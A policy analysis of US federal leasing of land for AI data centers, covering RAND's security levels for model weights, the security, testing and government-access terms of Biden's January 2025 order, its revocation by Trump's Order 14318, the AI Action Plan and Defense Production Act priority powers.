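When Biden signed the order, RAND had already published a more exact way to describe how secure model weights should be. Its 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The three highest are the most relevant to a site that foreign governments might target.

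| Level | Attackers it should stop | Outside standard it includes | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | SP 800-171, and later the top level of the Defense Department's certification scheme | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them; data centers guarded or locked at all times | 2 |
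| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | FedRAMP High | Isolated storage for weights; hardware limits on outgoing data; vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | 8 |

The hardware limits on data transfer at SL4 rely on the large size of model weights, which RAND estimated at terabytes for frontier models. A thief could copy a hypothetical two-terabyte model in about 33 minutes through a connection that carries a gigabyte per second. If the hardware allowed only a megabyte per second, the copy would take about 23 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive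 to legitimate work.

The order's reference to FedRAMP's high level and its control of investors match measures that RAND introduces at SL4. But the order did not mention isolated storage, limits on outgoing data or layers of security, so a site could have met both terms while remaining far below SL4. A company that vets its investors carefully can still lose its model weights to a dishonest engineer, and RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere.

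The order's stated aim was to keep powerful AI from adversaries, which points to SL4 or SL5. Requiring SL5 would have been unrealistic, because RAND judged in 2024 that achieving it was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. The experts also disagreed about what the top levels needed. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They disagreed much less about SL3 and hardly at all about the two lowest levels. The order could therefore have set SL3 as a minimum and left the higher levels for later, which would have given bidders a feasible requirement to price.

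### What has replaced or updated these standards

Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before the hardware rules were due. But his administration's AI Action Plan still called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers that month, and NIST took up the work. In August 2025 it proposed a series of AI "overlays", which adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to particular uses (Collins 2025).

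*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from July 2026, is NIST's most relevant publication so far. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already had security guidance, and lists the added dangers, including theft of models, dishonest insiders and tampering with firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls hardware. It also describes a "trust dilemma" in shared data centers, where users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators have to guard against malicious code from either. A lessee on federal land that rents its data center to several AI companies would have the same problem.

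The draft covers a narrower range of protections than section 4(h)(iv) did. It deals with the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, staff and most supply-chain questions to separate work. It is voluntary for private companies. The framework for a whole AI data center is still unfinished.

Other groups have developed RAND's levels further. The agenda that NIST (2026) published for its July workshop on AI data centers lists a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and another on an SL5 overlay. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of that overlay, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. To withstand an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, they would keep the model weights in enclaves, each inside a single building and on an isolated network. Transfers too large for an enclave's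 limited connection would have to go on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, as some companies now do.

The overlay also suggests that the order's schedule would have been difficult. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as shielded buildings and chips with built-in security. They note that current commercial chips still fall short, partly because manufacturers do not design the chips' protections to withstand physical attacks. The 2025 order set the target date for starting construction two weeks before the hardware rules were due, so a lessee that met the target would have begun building before it knew the rules and might then have had to redesign parts of the site.

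*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's approach from weights to know-how, proposing five security levels for the techniques that improve AI systems. The 2025 order required protection for "data, and other property" as well as weights, but fences and encrypted servers are a poor defense when an employee can sometimes give away a technique in a short conversation. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for data centers that only run finished models, in which some connections physically allow data to flow in only one direction. RAND's researchers believe that companies could build it with proven technology, though the limits on connectivity, software and physical access make it suitable mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

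These documents are much more specific than anything Commerce could have chosen in January 2025, but they are not binding on their own. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and advances in phases, and that governments could then write into procurement and export rules. A separate RAND study describes several ways to enforce AI security standards, from government regulation of high-risk developers to certification by an industry group. An agency that leases land can do this more simply, by citing a voluntary standard in the lease to make it compulsory for the lessee.

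## January 2025: government access to models and computing power in the Biden order

The January 2025 order sought to protect AI models from theft and to give the government access to them. Three of the ten lease terms in section 4(h) dealt with access. The first required a testing agreement with the AI Safety Institute, the second required lessees to support national security work and offer the government their models, and the third concerned computing power for small companies. The qualifiers that weakened the security terms also applied to these three.

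### The testing agreement

Section 4(h)(v) required firms that owned or operated frontier AI data centers on the leased land to sign a memorandum of understanding with the institute "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". This work was meant to assess the national security and other significant risks of any model developed, acquired, modified, run or stored at the site or in the course of work there.

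The institute had already signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they set up a framework for the institute to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. Both companies joined voluntarily, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding.

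The lease term would have been compulsory and much broader than the agreements by OpenAI and Anthropic to share their major new models. The order covered every model at a site, even a small one that a tenant only stored there. The order was weaker on timing because it did not require access before release, so an operator could have complied by helping to test models that customers had been using for months.

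If the lease agreements had been nonbinding, like the August ones, a lessee could have met the lease term by signing one and then given the institute nothing to test. An agency could have prevented this by making the lease depend on continued cooperation, much as a bank's renewed lease on a military base ends if its operating agreement does.

The order did not specify the tests. The best guide to what they would have covered is Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, which set policy on AI in military and intelligence work. It made the institute the government's main contact for AI companies that volunteer their models for testing, and directed it to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests were to measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed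 up the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the creation of other models with such abilities. FedScoop noted that the institute had reached its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic by then, so it had two likely candidates.

NSM-25 assigned some tests to other agencies. The Energy Department led on nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency had to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. A lessee's agreement with the institute would not by itself have given either agency access to a model. That access would have been easier to arrange on Energy Department land, because the department already had a pact on evaluating AI safety with Commerce, the institute's parent department. The pact took effect in the summer of 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Energy and Commerce Departments Sign Pact to Evaluate AI Safety* (2024).

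Neither the order nor NSM-25 let the institute block a model's release. Under NSM-25, if an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding to the developer, with any recommendations for reducing the risk. A developer at a leased site could have ignored both unless its contract required it to act.

### Assessments and supply for national security

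The first duty in Section 4(h)(vii) required firms that owned or operated AI data centers on federal sites to take "appropriate steps" to advance the use of AI for national security, military preparedness and intelligence operations, with appropriate safeguards. This duty was too general to enforce easily. It applied even to data centers too small to train a frontier model.

The order also required lessees to work with the government on regular assessments of the national security implications of models developed on federal sites. These assessments would have gone beyond the institute's tests. Under NSM-25, the agencies that might use a model, not the institute, judge whether it suits the government's own national security work. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* describes evaluations of both models' risks and "their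 potential to advance national-security objectives". A lessee could therefore have dealt with one group of officials looking for dangers and another looking for military uses. The order did not name the agency that would run the assessments, set their frequency, or give the company a right to see the results.

Lessees also had to commit to giving the government access to these models, and to "critical resources derivative of such models", for national security applications. The commitment covered only models developed on federal sites. The order's other terms list "developed" and "modified" separately, so a company that trained a model elsewhere and adapted it on an Army base could have argued that it owed the government no access. A company could also have easily avoided the commitment by training its models on private land and using the federal site only to run them for customers.

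The order does not define "access" either. NSM-25 uses the term "critical technical artifacts" for information, including model weights, that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model. The supply clause does not use that term. A company could plausibly have complied by selling the government an ordinary connection to its servers while keeping the weights. Such a connection would not have worked for a classified network cut off from the internet, where the model has to run on machines inside the network. The phrase about derivative resources may have meant smaller models made from the main one, but the order gives no examples.

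### What the price clause gives the buyer

Companies had to provide this access "at terms at least no less favorable than current market rates". "Favorable" most naturally means favorable to the government, so the price could not exceed the market rate.

The commitment to supply is the more valuable part, because the government can usually pay the market price without any special right but usually cannot make an unwilling company sell. A developer that disliked military work could have turned down an ordinary contract, but would have found it much harder to refuse with this commitment in its lease.

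The clause does not promise the government a discount, or even the lowest price other customers pay. Suppose a company lists a model at $10 per million tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to measure usage) but charges its largest customers $6. An agency that uses 100 billion tokens a year would pay $1 million at the list price and $600,000 at the discounted price. The company could argue that either price is a market rate. A clause entitling the government to the lowest price any customer pays would have settled the question in the agency's favor.

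Because the government would have paid the "current" market rate, it would have paid less when prices fell, unlike an agency that credits a lessee with a fixed price for 25 years of computing power. It would also have paid more when prices rose, perhaps during the same emergency that made it need the model. If only one company sells a model of a given quality, the market rate is more or less whatever that company charges.

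The clause did not give the government priority over other customers. If the data center was full when the Defense Department asked for capacity, the lessee could have said that the department had to wait like every other customer under market terms. Only a priority-use clause would have ruled out that response, and the order did not include one. The order also did not specify an amount of capacity, a response time, or a period for which a company had to keep an older model running.

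The government did not promise to buy anything. The commitment had to be consistent with procurement law, so an agency that wanted a lessee's model would still have needed a separate contract and money from Congress. The order also directed agencies to follow federal budget-scoring rules, under which some long-term commitments count against an agency's budget up front. It provided for in-kind rent but did not require any lessee to pay in computing power.

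### The rules borrowed from other documents

The supply commitment had to be consistent with NSM-25 and with a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. NSM-25 required the framework to identify AI activities that agencies must not undertake and "high impact" activities, which need minimum safeguards such as testing, human oversight and continued monitoring. Agencies could waive the safeguards through a formal process.

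These rules bind the agencies, so for a lessee they were mainly reassurance. A company that had to sell its model to the military would have known that some uses were off limits, but it could not have enforced those limits, because NSM-25 creates no rights for outsiders and officials could revise the framework without consulting the company.

The order also required companies, to the extent feasible, to develop and provide their models in a way that prevented vendor lock-in, which occurs when changing suppliers becomes so expensive that a customer stays with its present one. This included following the measures in section 5 of *M-24-18* (2024), a memo on buying AI issued by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and purchasing.

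*OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024), whose full text is in AGORA, requires vendors to train agency staff and document the system well enough for a competitor to take it over. Vendors must also support moving data and models elsewhere, provide pricing information across the system's life, and charge no fee when an agency takes its data away. With a few exceptions, they cannot stop agencies from sharing that pricing information with one another. That sharing would have made the price clause more useful, because an agency that can see what others pay has some evidence of the market rate.

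M-24-18 does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems, while the supply commitment covered only national security applications. The order would therefore have used leases to extend the lock-in measures to buyers that the memo exempts. That may have been deliberate, since the exemption means agencies don't have to demand those terms, not that they can't.

One measure that could have alarmed AI companies requires vendors to give agencies "appropriate rights" to models "first produced in performance of the contract", including rights to copy them and distribute them to the public. In an ordinary purchase, that phrase refers to work done for the agency. If a lease had simply cited section 5, a careful lawyer would have asked for a sentence confirming that the phrase did not cover commercial models trained at the site.

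These references soon became outdated. In April 2025, before the departments' deadline for picking winning bidders, OMB replaced M-24-18 with a new memo. AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* shows that the new memo kept the aims of data portability and interoperability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance in June 2026. A lease that cited the 2024 documents by name would have needed to specify whether it meant the original text or any successor.

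### Computing power for startups

The third access term, section 4(h)(viii), would have benefited private users by requiring firms with frontier AI data centers on federal sites to develop plans to offer computing power to startups and small firms for commercial use. The plans had to offer "nondiscriminatory" terms, with few barriers to joining, leaving or using other systems alongside. The requirement did not cover computing power dedicated to frontier AI training or allocated under another provision.

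In Biden's public statement, the White House announced that some of the new capacity would be "committed for use by small businesses and startups", but the order required only a plan for this. It set no minimum share of capacity and no price, and it did not expressly oblige the lessee to carry out the plan.

How much capacity the term covered is debatable. Running models for customers is not frontier training, so on a literal reading an AI company had to plan to share the servers it used for that work. Lessees would surely have argued that the term covered only spare capacity. Either way, the lessee decided how much capacity to dedicate to training, and one that dedicated all of it would have had none left to offer. Startups would probably have gained most from the gaps between large training runs, but it is hard to plan a business around those gaps.

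"Nondiscriminatory" is also open to interpretation. Suppose a cloud company publishes one price list with volume discounts. The same list applies to every customer, but a startup pays more per hour than a large company. M-24-18 encourages agencies to consider whether vendors avoid bulk pricing arrangements, partly for this reason, but the startup term does not cite the memo.

This term covered only commercial use by firms, so universities and nonprofits did not benefit from it. NSM-25 dealt with them separately, through a pilot program for sharing computing power with researchers. A startup that a lessee turned away could not have relied on the order in court, because section 11 states that the order creates no enforceable rights. Its best option would have been to complain to the agency that owned the land.

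The order gave more help to small firms as bidders. With the usual exceptions, the two secretaries had to select at least one joint proposal from two or more small or medium-sized organizations if a qualified group applied. They also had to consult the Attorney General about how their choices would affect competition in AI.

### Objections to the access terms

When President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticized its "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements", not its access terms. Prospective lessees would still have had reasons to resist those terms.

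Evaluating models takes engineers' time and computing power, and the order might have made lessees pay the government's share of the cost as well as their own. Section 4(h)(iii) made them responsible for costs that agencies and others incurred from work under the leasing framework. Its examples include environmental reviews, transmission lines and decommissioning, so the drafters were probably not thinking of model tests, but the wording could cover them. The sums would have been small compared with the cost of the site. If a lessee assigned 50 people to evaluations at a hypothetical $500,000 each per year, it would spend $25 million a year, or 0.025 percent of the $100 billion planned for Paducah. Holding back a finished model until test results arrived could cost far more in lost revenue, but the order did not require anyone to wait.

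The objection to compelled cooperation is stronger. The institute's existing partnerships depended on companies choosing to take part, and NSM-25 repeatedly describes the testing as voluntary. A company that has to cooperate may do the minimum and let its lawyers decide what to share. The order would also have burdened firms on federal land but not their competitors on private land, which gave firms a reason to build elsewhere.

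The usual defense of these conditions is that nobody has to lease federal land, and a landlord may ask for something in return for a scarce site. This argument is convincing for a large developer that can choose among sites. It is less convincing for a small AI company whose cloud provider happens to put its work on a federal site, because that company took no part in the deal. The extra burden on OpenAI and Anthropic would have been modest, since they had already agreed to share their most important models.

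Later experience with voluntary testing is mixed. CPO Magazine reported in 2026 that Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company had submitted models for some form of security testing, but that few details were public. It quotes Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at the security company Noma, who thinks voluntary programs can work if they create real accountability. A lease term could have supplied some of that accountability by giving the agency a contract to enforce. Industry still strongly resisted even a limited federal role. After companies objected, Trump scrapped one version of an order on reviewing powerful models before release and signed another two weeks later, according to CIO Dive.

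Many AI companies restrict how customers may use their models, and the 2025 order did not settle whether those restrictions would bind the government when companies were compelled to supply the military. A company could have argued that its standard usage rules were part of the "market" terms on which it had promised to sell. The 2026 memorandum that replaced NSM-25 leaves less room for this argument. It directs national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the agencies' missions depend, or disable or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval.

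The testing agreement extended to models that a tenant only ran or stored at the site, and this is its hardest feature to defend in full. It could have covered a bank's internal model, or a backup copy of a model belonging to a company that had never dealt with the government. It could also have applied at sites where nobody trained anything, because the order defines a frontier AI data center by what it is capable of training. Cloud operators generally promise not to look inside their customers' systems, so a lessee might not have known which models it had to help evaluate.

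Including models that only run at a site makes sense, however, because people misuse a model when it is running, and its danger depends on what it can do and who can use it. If the agreement had covered only models trained on federal land, companies could have avoided it as easily as they could avoid the supply commitment. The institute was also unlikely to pursue every small model. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in an interview cited in CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that it focused on advanced AI, especially frontier models.

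That reply depends on the institute's restraint, which a later director could abandon. Agencies could have written the limit into the agreements by covering only models above a set level of capability, wherever the developer trained them. The agreements could also have required tenants to declare such models to the operator. The testing duty would then have applied to the models that worried the government and not to a bank renting a few servers.

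## January to July 2025: an unfinished program, its revocation and the Trump order

No company ever had to accept these access or security terms. President Trump took office six days after Biden signed the January 2025 order and left it in force until July 23, so agencies still had to run the leasing program it set up. They took some of the early steps late and had not opened a competition by July.

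### The deadlines and what happened

| Deadline | What the January order required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites | The Energy Department named 16 possible sites on April 3 |
| March 31, 2025 | Both departments open competitions, to close within 30 days | The Energy Department issued a request for information on April 7; the Air Force issued the first military solicitation in October |
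| June 30, 2025 | Both departments announce winners and develop frameworks for their leases | There were no winners, because no competition had opened |
| January 1, 2026 | Target date for starting construction | The Energy Department kept a target of the end of 2025 |
| January 14, 2026 | The Defense Department issues rules on protecting computing hardware | Trump had revoked the order nearly six months earlier |

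Missing these dates had no legal consequences. The Federal Register text required sites only "if possible", and the order created no enforceable rights, so a developer that had prepared a bid for March could not sue when no competition opened.

The Energy Department made the most progress. Its *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) appeared 34 days after the deadline for naming three sites. The list included research laboratories near Chicago and on Long Island, as well as Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. A weapons site already has fences, armed guards and staff with security clearances, which could help protect a lessee's equipment from theft. But a commercial data center would bring in construction crews, suppliers and customers' technicians, and officials would have to protect the site's own secrets from them.

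On April 7 the Department of Energy issued a request for information, which Perkins Coie's *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* (2025) describes as groundwork for future competitive solicitations. Responding to such a request is voluntary, doesn't bind a company and doesn't win it a lease. The department's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) lists its subjects as development approaches, technology, operating models and economics. That list doesn't include security as a separate subject, although a company describing how it would operate a site would almost certainly mention who would guard it. The January order would have required applicants to submit a separate security plan.

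The department wanted construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, nearly the same targets as the January order. Responses were due on May 7, which left less than eight months before the construction target to hold a competition, negotiate a lease and finish the environmental reviews. On July 24, the day after the revocation, the department narrowed its list to four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

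### The AI Safety Institute gets a new name

In early June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the January order's testing partner, the AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with regulation that, in his view, officials had wrongly justified on national security grounds.

CAISI kept much of the institute's work. Lutnick directed it to reach voluntary agreements with AI developers and to test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems, including whether they contained backdoors.

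The new name alone would not have invalidated a lease term that referred to the institute, since a renamed office normally keeps its duties. The new approach was more of a problem, because if the lease frameworks had come out on June 30, Commerce would have had to run the order's compulsory testing agreements through an office it had just relaunched as industry's voluntary partner.

The January order had also assigned the institute a comprehensive evaluation of the security implications of important publicly available models. This task did not depend on leases, because anyone can download the models. CAISI did something similar in September 2025, when it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

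### The reason for the revocation

Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), replaced the January order. Section 4 revokes that order in one sentence, without giving a reason. The White House fact sheet explains the revocation by criticizing "DEI and climate requirements", and REGlobal's *Federal Action to Fuel Data Center Boom* repeats that description.

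The part about climate is accurate. One of the ten lease terms in section 4(h) required enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, and another required lessees to explore further clean energy. The DEI requirements are harder to find. The word "diversity" appears once in section 4, which set up the leasing program, in a passage about geology. Officials may have been thinking of the provisions on union labor, prevailing wages, air pollution near communities and consultation with tribes. These influenced which sites and bidders the departments would choose, but none was among the ten lease terms.

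Five of the ten terms were about security or access, and the stated reason does not explain their removal. Trump could have deleted the climate and labor provisions and kept the rest, but that would have taken some rewriting. The security and access terms relied on a 2023 order that he had revoked, a purchasing memo that the White House budget office had replaced in April, and an institute that now had a different name and approach. Every deadline for sites, competitions and winners had also passed. The administration may have objected to the security terms or may have thought them not worth saving, and neither document shows which.

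The revocation canceled the president's instruction to the departments but left their powers under the leasing laws intact, so officials can still write leases that require lessees to protect model weights. But that requirement was the presidential default until July 23, and officials who include it now have to justify it to bidders without citing an order.

### Which projects qualify under the new order

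Order 14318 promotes "Data Center Projects," which it defines as facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference (running finished models), simulation or synthetic data production. The January order's test was whether a site could train a model near the state of the art. Under the new definition, a data center of that size that only answers customer service questions qualifies just as one that trains the world's most capable model does. Electricity use is much easier to verify than training capability, but it is a poor guide to what a thief could steal from the site.

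The order's benefits go to "Qualifying Projects". A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million in capital spending, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, if it protects national security, or if the Secretary of Defense, Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it. A Data Center Project exceeds 100 megawatts by definition, so it should qualify automatically. The other criteria therefore matter mainly for "Covered Component" projects, such as chip factories, gas turbine plants and power lines.

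A project that qualifies because it "protects national security" does not have to be secure itself. The order sets no test for this route, and a factory that makes transformers could plausibly use it. The order mentions data protection software only in a list of products whose makers may receive support, and does not require data centers to install it.

The support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to purchase what a project will produce. Agencies could use this support to recover some of the lost terms indirectly. They could attach security conditions to a loan, or use an offtake agreement to secure computing power for the government, which the January order never guaranteed in any particular amount. But the Trump order does not require such conditions.

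Most of the remaining sections speed up permits. For example, they direct agencies to find or create exclusions from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Agencies are also to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger a review. That presumption covers only financing, so leasing federal land could still require a review.

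### What the new order provides for federal land

Section 9 sets different rules for civilian and military land. The Interior and Energy Departments must consult industry, then offer "appropriate authorizations" for sites they identify. They must also consult Commerce on which project sponsors should receive them. The subsection does not mention competition or security, whereas the January order required the Energy Department to hold a public competition and weigh sixteen criteria.

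Commerce could use the consultation to screen investors by objecting to a sponsor because of its foreign backers. But the order does not require Commerce to check for foreign backers, and it defines the sponsor as the lead provider of financial and other support. The old reporting term would also have covered lesser investors in the site and in the AI models running there.

The Secretary of Defense is to lease military land competitively under section 2667 "as and when" he considers it necessary or desirable, so he could lawfully decide never to lease any. The leases are meant to support the department's "energy, workforce, and mission needs, subject to security and force protection considerations".

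That final phrase is the only security wording in the order that bears directly on a lease. It most naturally refers to the security of the base, because it mentions force protection and limits the department's leasing rather than the lessee's conduct. It lets the secretary refuse a data center next to an ammunition store or require a fence. "Security" alone is broad enough to include cybersecurity and model weights, so an official could cite the phrase to support a lease term on either, but the order does not require one.

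"Mission needs" is similarly open to interpretation. It could support a request for computing power as rent or for priority in an emergency, but it could equally mean jobs near the base and a backup power plant.

The following table compares the ten lease terms in the January order with the nearest provisions of Order 14318.

| Term in section 4(h) of the January order | Counterpart in Order 14318 |
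|---|---|
| (i) Targets for starting construction and reaching full operation | No dates; faster permits |
| (ii) New clean power to match the data center's use | None; the power sources it promotes include gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal |
| (iii) Lessee pays all costs, including the land's fair market value | None; possible federal loans, grants and tax incentives. Section 2667 still requires market rent on military land |
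| (iv) Technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, covering model weights | None; military leasing is "subject to security and force protection considerations" |
| (v) Testing agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| (vi) Reports on investors, and limits on those who pose a security risk | None; Commerce advises on the choice of lead sponsors for Interior and Energy land |
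| (vii) Support for national security work, recurring assessments, and government access to models | None specific; military leases are to support "mission needs" |
| (viii) Plan to offer computing power to startups and small firms | None |
| (ix) Exploration of further clean energy | None |
| (x) Use of advanced chips made in the United States, or a plan to qualify them | None for lessees; chip factories can receive support |

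### The AI Action Plan

On the day he signed Order 14318, Trump released a broader policy document, *America's AI Action Plan*. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 near-term federal actions in it, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan makes recommendations to agencies and imposes no requirements on companies, but it addresses several subjects that the order omits.

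The plan recommends that federal agencies with large landholdings identify sites suitable for big data centers and the power plants that supply them. It also calls for security guardrails to keep adversaries from inserting sensitive inputs into this infrastructure. Under the plan, the AI computing stack should consist of American products, and the energy and telecommunications systems that support it should contain no information technology hardware or software from foreign adversaries. The term "foreign adversary" comes from the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules, which in 2025 listed China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela.

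This recommendation addresses a different risk from the January order's investor terms. It deals with hidden flaws in foreign-made equipment such as network switches, while the investor terms deal with foreign investors who could demand access to the server room. A careful lease would cover both. The plan also doesn't define "American products." American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make a large share of them, so whether those chips qualify depends on whether design or manufacture counts. The January order was clearer because it referred to chips fabricated in the United States.

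The plan's proposed standards for high-security AI data centers are for sites that serve the military and intelligence agencies, so they would not automatically apply to a commercial tenant on leased land. For commercial developers, the plan recommends that the government work with leading companies to protect their AI from hackers and dishonest insiders, and that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. These proposals resemble two of the revoked lease terms, but they are voluntary and not tied to land.

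The plan goes further than the January order in one respect. It recommends that the Defense Department secure priority access to computing resources in a national emergency through agreements with cloud providers, operators of computing infrastructure and other companies. The January order would have given the government a right to buy access to models at market rates, but no priority over other customers.

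### How a priority-use clause works

A priority-use clause matters only when a data center is full. The Defense Department can rent spare chips like any other customer, but when there are none, the clause obliges the operator to interrupt another customer to free some for the department.

The clause has to define its trigger. The United States usually has dozens of declared national emergencies in force at once, many of them supporting sanctions, so a clause that applied in any declared emergency could in practice be invoked at any time. Companies would prefer a narrower trigger, such as a written finding by the Secretary of Defense that a particular conflict requires the capacity.

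The clause also has to set an amount, a price, a response time and a limit on how long the department can keep the chips. If an operator had 100,000 AI chips and the clause let the department claim a fifth of them for 90 days, the bill at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would be 20,000 × 24 × 90 × $2, or $86.4 million. Annual payments under a military lease are capped at $500,000, so the department would have to pay through a separate procurement contract.

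If the government takes capacity under the clause, the operator's customers lose the chips. An AI company in the middle of a training run can save a checkpoint and resume later, so it loses time but little work. A company that serves a model to its own users needs somewhere else to run it almost immediately. If those companies' contracts do not allow for interruption, the operator must breach either the clause or the contracts. The lessee therefore needs a flow-down term in each customer's contract giving notice that the government may take the capacity.

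Priority use also creates a security problem. Government work would start on machines that had recently held a commercial model's weights, and the tenant would get the machines back after they had held military data. The operator would have to clear memory and storage at each handover. Classified work is much harder because it needs approved buildings, cleared staff and isolated networks, which cannot be set up in a few days. Without that preparation and regular practice, a right to 20,000 chips might produce very little useful computing in the first weeks of a war.

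The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is a useful precedent. Airlines commit aircraft to the Defense Department for emergencies, in stages set in advance, in return for the chance to compete for its peacetime transport business. The department activated part of the fleet in August 2021 to help move people evacuated from Afghanistan. In a data center lease, the land and a quick grid connection could take the place of the peacetime business. But the Action Plan does not link priority computing access to federal land, and agreements with the largest cloud companies would probably secure more computing than clauses in a few leases.

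### Rated orders under the Defense Production Act

The government can also claim priority without a clause. Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require businesses to accept and prioritize federal contracts for materials and services as needed for national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Agencies do this by placing rated orders, which carry a priority code. A company must accept a rated order unless an exception applies, for example because it does not supply the item, and must reschedule other work if necessary to deliver on time. Orders rated DX take precedence over those rated DO, and both take precedence over ordinary commercial orders. The company may not charge more because the order is rated. The Defense Department estimates that it uses the system about 300,000 times a year, so the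 power does not depend on an emergency.

Rated orders avoid the long contract chain because the government can place them directly with the company that controls the chips, even if that company has never dealt with the agency that owns the land. The company must then place rated orders with the suppliers it needs. The Act also protects companies from liability for damages when obeying an order makes them break another contract.

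But a rated order can only require a company to provide what it can supply. An investment firm that leases out empty server halls does not sell computing, so ordering it to provide computing would fail. An AI company that already sells access to its model would struggle to refuse an order for that access. It is much less clear that an order could force the company to hand over the model's weights or supply a version without the usual restrictions, because it may never have offered either for sale.

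Rated orders can also be slow. The ordinary rules give a company 10 working days to accept or reject a DX order and 15 for a DO order, although emergency preparedness orders can have much shorter deadlines. Accepting an order does not make a commercial cluster fit for military work. A negotiated clause can require the operator to prepare and rehearse in peacetime, which is the best argument for including one even though the government already has the power to compel.

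### Whether the Defense Production Act is still in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have lasted only a few months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), the powers were due to end on September 30, 2025, but Congress did not extend them until that November, when it moved the date to January 30, 2026. The defense authorization act of December 2025 then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

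The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), dated August 2, moved the Defense Production Act's expiry date to December 11, 2026. It was part of a temporary funding bill, which Trump signed on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026) reports that on October 22 he invoked the Act to allow financial incentives for oil production and refining. This used the Act's funding powers and involved no rated orders, but the same expiry date applies to both.

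In late October, Congress had not decided what would happen after December 11. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms*, published on October 29, 2026, predicted that Congress would choose among full-year laws, another short extension and a mixture of the two. A bill, H.R. 7688, to overhaul the Act was also before Congress.

Four sections of the Act never expire. One contains the protection from liability, and another is the basis for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and some foreign deals for land near military bases. The committee can still stop some of the investors the January order was meant to exclude. But unlike the January order's term, its reviews cover only foreign investors, and they often don't cover passive stakes, such as a foreign pension fund's share in an American investment firm.

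If the rest of the Act lapsed, the military could use an older power in the Selective Service Act, which lets the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces. That power covers "articles or materials", which describes ammunition much better than computing time. A priority-use clause in a 25-year lease would remain in force whether or not Congress renewed the Act.

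## Energy Department sites, September 2025 to late 2026

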